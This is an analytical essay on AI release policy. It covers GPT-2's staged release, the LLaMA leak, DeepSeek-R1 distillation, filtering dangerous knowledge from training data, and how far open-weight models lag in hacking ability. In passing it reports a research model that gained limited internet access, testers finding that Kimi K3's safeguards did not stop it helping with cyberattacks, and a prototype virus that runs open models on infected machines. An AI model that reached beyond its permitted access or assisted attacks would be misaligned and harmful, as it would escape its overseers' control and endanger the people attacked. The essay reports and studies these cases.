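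Clark also regretted that OpenAI had predicted most of the misuses without running experiments. It had warned of impersonation, for example, but never tested it. He praised the study of synthetic news as an exception. Its results came out months after the February announcement, so the criticism applies mainly to the announcement. The staged release gave researchers time to collect some of the missing evidence, an advantage he did not mention.

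He suspected that withholding GPT-2 led more people to replicate it, because it made more of them want to "prove us wrong". He cited the models Grover, OpenGPT-2 from students at Brown University, and CTRL from the software company Salesforce.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 seems to have provoked some developers and encouraged others to be careful. OpenGPT-2's makers published it partly to show that they could. But Grover's developers held back their larger versions at first, much as OpenAI had done, and Salesforce published CTRL with an analysis of its effects on society. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the decision to publish CTRL also drew on joint work on publication norms. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, planned to release a replication of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

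The number of replications is also the wrong thing to count. If OpenAI had released the full model in February, anyone could have downloaded it, so there would have been less reason to rebuild it whether or not withholding it provoked anyone. To test Clark's claim, a historian would need to know when and why each team started work, and how many teams replicated models of similar interest that their developers had released normally. The useful measure is how soon people outside OpenAI could use a model as good as GPT-2, and how many of them did. Immediate release would almost certainly have given more people access sooner, at least for the first few months.

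### A model that became 200 times cheaper

Clark's strongest argument is that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper as quickly as GPT-2 did. He cited a public estimate that the model cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, the same figure as Howard's, and calculated that better chips and algorithms had cut this to about $250 by 2024. That is a 200-fold fall in five years, or a halving about every eight months.

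This argument is convincing about permanent control, but OpenAI had only tried to delay the model's release. Over the nine months of the staged release, the same rate would have cut the price by a little more than half, which would have made no difference to a government and little to a student without a research budget.

By the same arithmetic, there would be more time to prepare defences against costlier models. If prices kept halving every eight months, a model that cost $100 million to train would take about seven years to come down to $50,000. GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, offers a rough check. OpenAI offered it through an API in 2020, and the first openly available model of its size, Meta's OPT-175B, came out in May 2022. By comparison, OpenGPT-2 appeared about six months after the GPT-2 announcement.

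The rate at which the price of training falls may depend on publication norms, since some of the fall came from better algorithms, many of which researchers had published. An attacker who can steal the weights doesn't have to pay for training.

Clark drew wider lessons for policy. He found himself increasingly at odds with proposals for:

- licences to develop AI systems;
- rules that make it harder or more expensive to deploy large open-source models;
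- a worldwide halt to AI development for some period;
- new government bodies that create compliance barriers to deployment;
- oversight in the name of "safety" without measured risks or worked-out accounts of the threat.

He feared that governments would never give back powers they had gained because of a mistaken forecast. He preferred a few ideas that would be good in any future to rules designed for only one. Licensing and compliance rules would also have burdened Anthropic, though his doubts about restricting open-source models went against the company's commercial interest.

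Clark still supported one proposal from 2019, in which OpenAI had asked governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI and measure how its capabilities were progressing. He supported it because disputes about AI policy often stem from different guesses about how fast particular abilities will improve. He had since argued for more funding for NIST, the American standards agency, and for tests by outside parties.

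Monitoring is an easy policy to support because it is useful whether or not the fears prove correct. But it doesn't settle what a government should do when a test finds something dangerous, and a government with no power to act could only publish the result. Clark partly conceded this limit when he wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if capabilities kept growing as he expected.

GPT-2 is also a weak precedent for models whose dangers researchers have measured. Its developers feared abilities that they had barely tested and that the model mostly lacked. More recent developers can point to cyber tests from 2026 in which models carried out complete attacks on practice networks. Clark's demand for strong evidence remains reasonable, but better evidence can also justify withholding a model.

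### What the stages mean now

In 2019 the stages were successively larger models, and anyone could download each one as it came out. Later writers used "staged release" to mean stages of access to a single model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outside auditors examine a model during a staged release, and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something embarrassing. OpenAI's partners had no such protection in 2019, since OpenAI chose them and had to approve what they published.

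*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts the image generator Stable Diffusion as an attempted staged release. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, let people use the model on its servers before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. This kind of staging requires good security from the start, because outsiders can already see what they would gain by stealing the weights.

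By 2026 OpenAI had added stages before public access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

In 2019, withholding GPT-2 was enough to make it safe, because the model could do no harm while it stayed inside OpenAI. Withholding a model is no longer enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies doubt that anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

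## Open-weight models and the limits of control

Developers have options between publishing a model and keeping it private. Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, described six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
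| Staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for simple requests | Midjourney |
| API | Access from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Open-weight models are in the last two rows of the table. A staged release is a timetable for releasing a model, and each stage can offer any of the other kinds of access.

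Solaiman treated gating (giving access only to approved people) as a separate choice. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model because the developer can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But if approved users download the weights, the developer can't tell whether they share them. Solaiman therefore called gated downloads technically unreliable, though still something of a barrier.

### The LLaMA leak

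Meta tried a gated download in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, requiring researchers to fill in a form to get the weights. Clark wrote in *Import AI 319* that Meta had sent them to seemingly anyone with a .edu address, which mostly means people at American universities. Someone then uploaded them to the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers, according to the Vice story quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

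At the end of February, Clark drafted an offer to bet readers $100 that the weights would be on a file-sharing service within six months. They appeared within days, before he had published the issue.

The leak mattered because the models were good. On several reasoning tests, the largest did as well as PaLM, an unreleased Google model with eight times as many parameters.

Issue 319 also describes an argument, common among people who work on AI governance, that governments and companies should limit the spread of models and of the computers that train them. Nobody fully knows what these models can do, the argument goes, so the more of them are in circulation, the greater the chance that someone will discover a dangerous ability in one that is already widespread.

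If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of finding a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each group's chance is one in a thousand, ten groups have about a 1% chance between them, and a thousand groups have about 63%.

These chances aren't really independent when everyone has a copy of the same model. If the model lacks the ability, a million people won't find it, and if the ability is obvious, the developer's testers should find it before release. The argument works best for abilities that the model has but that are hard to find. Some of the people searching will be researchers who would warn others, but a warning is less useful when nobody can withdraw the model.

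Clark reported this reasoning without fully adopting it. He said he was not claiming the release was "necessarily bad per se", and expected people to do a lot of great science with LLaMA. He objected to the incentives. Meta was using openness to stand out from its competitors, which he saw as a kind of "race to the bottom", from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion.

The leak didn't stop Meta from releasing model weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 2 among the important open-weight releases of July 2023, followed by Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024.

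A week after issue 319, Clark called the episode a "lab leak" for AI and an "uncontrolled experiment" in *Import AI 320*. People had run the two smallest LLaMA models on a MacBook, and someone had run the smallest on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, at ten seconds per token (a word or part of a word). Clark wrote that once a model runs on a laptop, it is basically "game over" for regulation based on control.

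Clark is right that regulators can't control how people use a model that is already public, because they can't inspect every laptop. But they may still have control over the next model. Meta trained LLaMA on more than a trillion tokens, which no laptop could have done, and a government could have regulated Meta. Clark's case against control became much stronger two years later, when a Chinese laboratory showed how cheaply other people could improve a model after its release.

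### How DeepSeek-R1 taught other models to reason

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 397*, described the training roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek started with V3, a strong general model of its own with about 700 billion parameters.
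2. It fine-tuned V3 on a small number of long chains of thought, so that the model would start out with the right habit.
3. It applied reinforcement learning on a large scale. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic that have clear solutions, and the training strengthened whatever led to good answers.
4. It used the improved model to generate worked examples, and added material on other skills such as writing and role-play.
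5. It fine-tuned V3 again on the resulting collection of about 800,000 examples.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned other companies' open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the same 800,000 examples. Each example contained a question, a chain of thought and an answer. Training one model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. The Qwen and Llama models needed no reinforcement learning of their own because they could imitate reasoning that R1 had generated. Some of them approached OpenAI's o1-mini at competitive programming and beat it on a set of mathematics problems.

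Clark thought this was the most overlooked part of the release. He argued that controlling reasoning models now required controlling the websites that serve them as well as chips and electricity, because the models' chains of thought are valuable training data. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, which made them harder to copy. With R1, anyone could download a model that produces such data, and DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method. Clark concluded that all these forms of control had become "moot", and he described proliferation as "guaranteed" in the issue's title.

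The following month, Clark (2025) returned to the claim in *Import AI 399*, writing that the startup Prime Intellect had "proved this out" by using R1 to make a free collection of 1.4 million reasoning examples, more than half of them in mathematics. The collection shows that R1 makes training data easy to produce, but this proves less than Clark suggested, because somebody still had to train a powerful model on the data.

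Another item in the same issue gives better evidence. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made a reasoning model called s1 from only 1,000 examples. They began with about 59,000 questions and discarded those that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left about 24,000. They chose 1,000 of these that covered many subjects and tended to need long reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the worked answers, which took about seven hours on a single high-end chip. Other sets of 1,000, chosen at random or only for length or variety, gave worse results. s1 did much better than the original Qwen at mathematics and science but fell well short of R1 and o1.

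The worked answers used to train s1 came from Google's Gemini, through an API. The reasoning in a closed model's outputs was therefore enough to improve an open model, without anyone outside Google seeing the closed model's weights. This supports Clark's point about controlling websites as well as chips, and it means that R1 helped reasoning spread but was not essential.

### Where the base models come from

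Each of these recipes starts with a strong base model. Clark acknowledged this in issue 397, when he called making a very powerful model "kind of easy (if you have a good model to start with)". The 800,000 examples improved Qwen and Llama, and the 1,000 examples improved Qwen, but Alibaba and Meta had already paid for most of the training. If they and a few other companies stopped publishing base models, hobbyists and universities would find it much harder to make new models, though they could keep improving the existing ones.

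In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot succeeded by scaling up known methods, whereas DeepSeek had been very quick to adopt reasoning with R1. So the most capable open models still depend on companies that can afford very large training runs.

Governments still have some influence through computing power, but using it can have unexpected effects. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' supply of advanced chips since 2022. An expert told the magazine that this shortage makes open weights more attractive to the laboratories, because other companies then run the models on their own hardware. Controls meant to hold back Chinese AI may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to release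 their models openly.

Proliferation was guaranteed only in the sense that nobody can withdraw R1 or the method behind it. A handful of companies still decide whether to make each new generation of models public. Clark (2026) implicitly accepted this in *Import AI 465* when he wrote about the consequences of Kimi K3 "if they go through with releasing the weights", which Moonshot later did.

### The case for open weights

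Open weights let researchers do experiments that are hard or impossible through an API. They can study a model's internal workings, retrain it, and keep the same version for as long as they need. The s1 project depended on Qwen's weights, and Clark thought it was "wonderful" to see universities rather than companies do such work.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't make it fully open to science. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Without that recipe, researchers often can't trace a model's behaviour to what it learned from. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) argues for the full release of models on these grounds.

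People can also adapt an open model to needs that a large company has no commercial reason to serve, and run it offline. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones.

The economic argument for open models is that they give customers an alternative to a few expensive suppliers. In a letter supporting open weights, Microsoft (2026) compared them to the open-source software on which American companies built their businesses. Microsoft also has an interest, because it sells the cloud computing on which many customers would run such models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and let other countries lead in open models.

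There is also a political argument. Solaiman wrote that if only rich organisations can build and run powerful systems, they gain influence over how those systems behave and over the direction of the field. Open weights reduce this influence because a developer can't change or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Some influence remains because the same few companies decide which models to publish.

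Clark has shown some sympathy with this worry, at least in fiction. The short story at the end of issue 319 is about a Moon made of gold, which a single ruler must guard because sharing it would destroy its value. In the end, people start a movement to destroy the Moon.

Clark also has a financial interest in the question. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models. Cheap rivals like these threaten the prices Clark's company, Anthropic, can charge. His contrast between the "controllable frontier" of closed models and the "lawless" spread of open ones favors Anthropic's products.

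But he has not always argued for that interest. He declined to condemn the LLaMA release, congratulated DeepSeek on its boldness and, in 2024, doubted that rules burdening large open-source models were wise. His conflict of interest is a good reason to check his claims about the dangers of open models. Many of them can be checked against other people's measurements, including his claims about how far these models lag behind.

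### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Since users can train away an open model's refusals, some developers try to keep it from ever learning dangerous material.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 425*, reported an experiment of this kind by EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team had a language model list key terms from about 25,000 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched the training data for documents containing more than two of these terms and passed them to a classifier tuned on expert-labelled examples. The team removed any document the classifier judged dangerous. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

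The team trained models with about 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models contained much less knowledge about dangerous biology but otherwise performed about as well. The knowledge was also hard to put back, even with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

The researchers admitted that someone with enough data and computing power could probably still succeed. They aimed to make this so expensive that few would try. The filter also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents. The models in the experiment were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

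Clark expected other developers to adopt the technique because it works, but the precedent scared him. Most people would agree with removing material that is mainly useful for making bioweapons, but he asked what would happen to information about explosives made from household goods, or to ideas that somebody in power considers "woke". Whoever writes the list of banned terms decides what a model can know, and users may never notice what is missing.

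Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the model's results on Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

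| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker who found the released model too weak could also have switched to DeepSeek's.

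Hacking skills are probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge of dangerous biology. A dangerous laboratory procedure is fairly specialised knowledge, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and debugging one, so the omni-use problem arises within a single model. Moonshot wanted to keep the coding skills and largely did. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

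### How far behind open models are in 2026

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score until the open model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
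|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. It was 93 days behind by then, because the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

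These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely explanation is that some developers tune their models to the public tests. Clark suspected this of Kimi K3, whose performance struck him as brittle outside the usual benchmarks. Closed laboratories may also have better models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap larger.

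The lag in hacking seems longer than the one Raschka gives for the leading Chinese models. In issue 465, Clark reported that the AI Security Institute had tested two Chinese open models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found them four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two models did worse when they had to chain many steps into a complete attack. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was six to seven months behind.

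When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, it was the strongest open model at hacking, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. If so, distillation may pass on test scores more easily than the hardest skills, which is another reason to doubt that proliferation is guaranteed at every level of ability. The testers also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

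If a lag of six or seven months holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that hacks as well as the Astra models. The institute similarly warned, based on its July results, that defenders had only a short time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities became available without the same safeguards.

Clark wrote in the same issue that most ideas about AI policy and safety rely on a few companies that can screen their customers and block misuse. He expected models like Kimi K3 to "completely change this". He also expected great benefits, including a boom in new businesses and more independence for anyone able to run such a model, along with harms that nobody could yet name.

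Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, though. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would take about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. Most users will therefore reach it through a company that hosts it, and a host can watch for abuse and close accounts much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. This gives regulators a point of control they didn't have with the small LLaMA models. That control won't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group that runs the model on rented machines.

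In *Import AI 467*, Clark described a prototype virus, built by researchers, that uses open-weight models to break into computers and then runs the models on the infected machines to plan its next attacks. A provider could stop a virus that depended on a closed model by closing the account, but this one runs on stolen computing power and needs no account.
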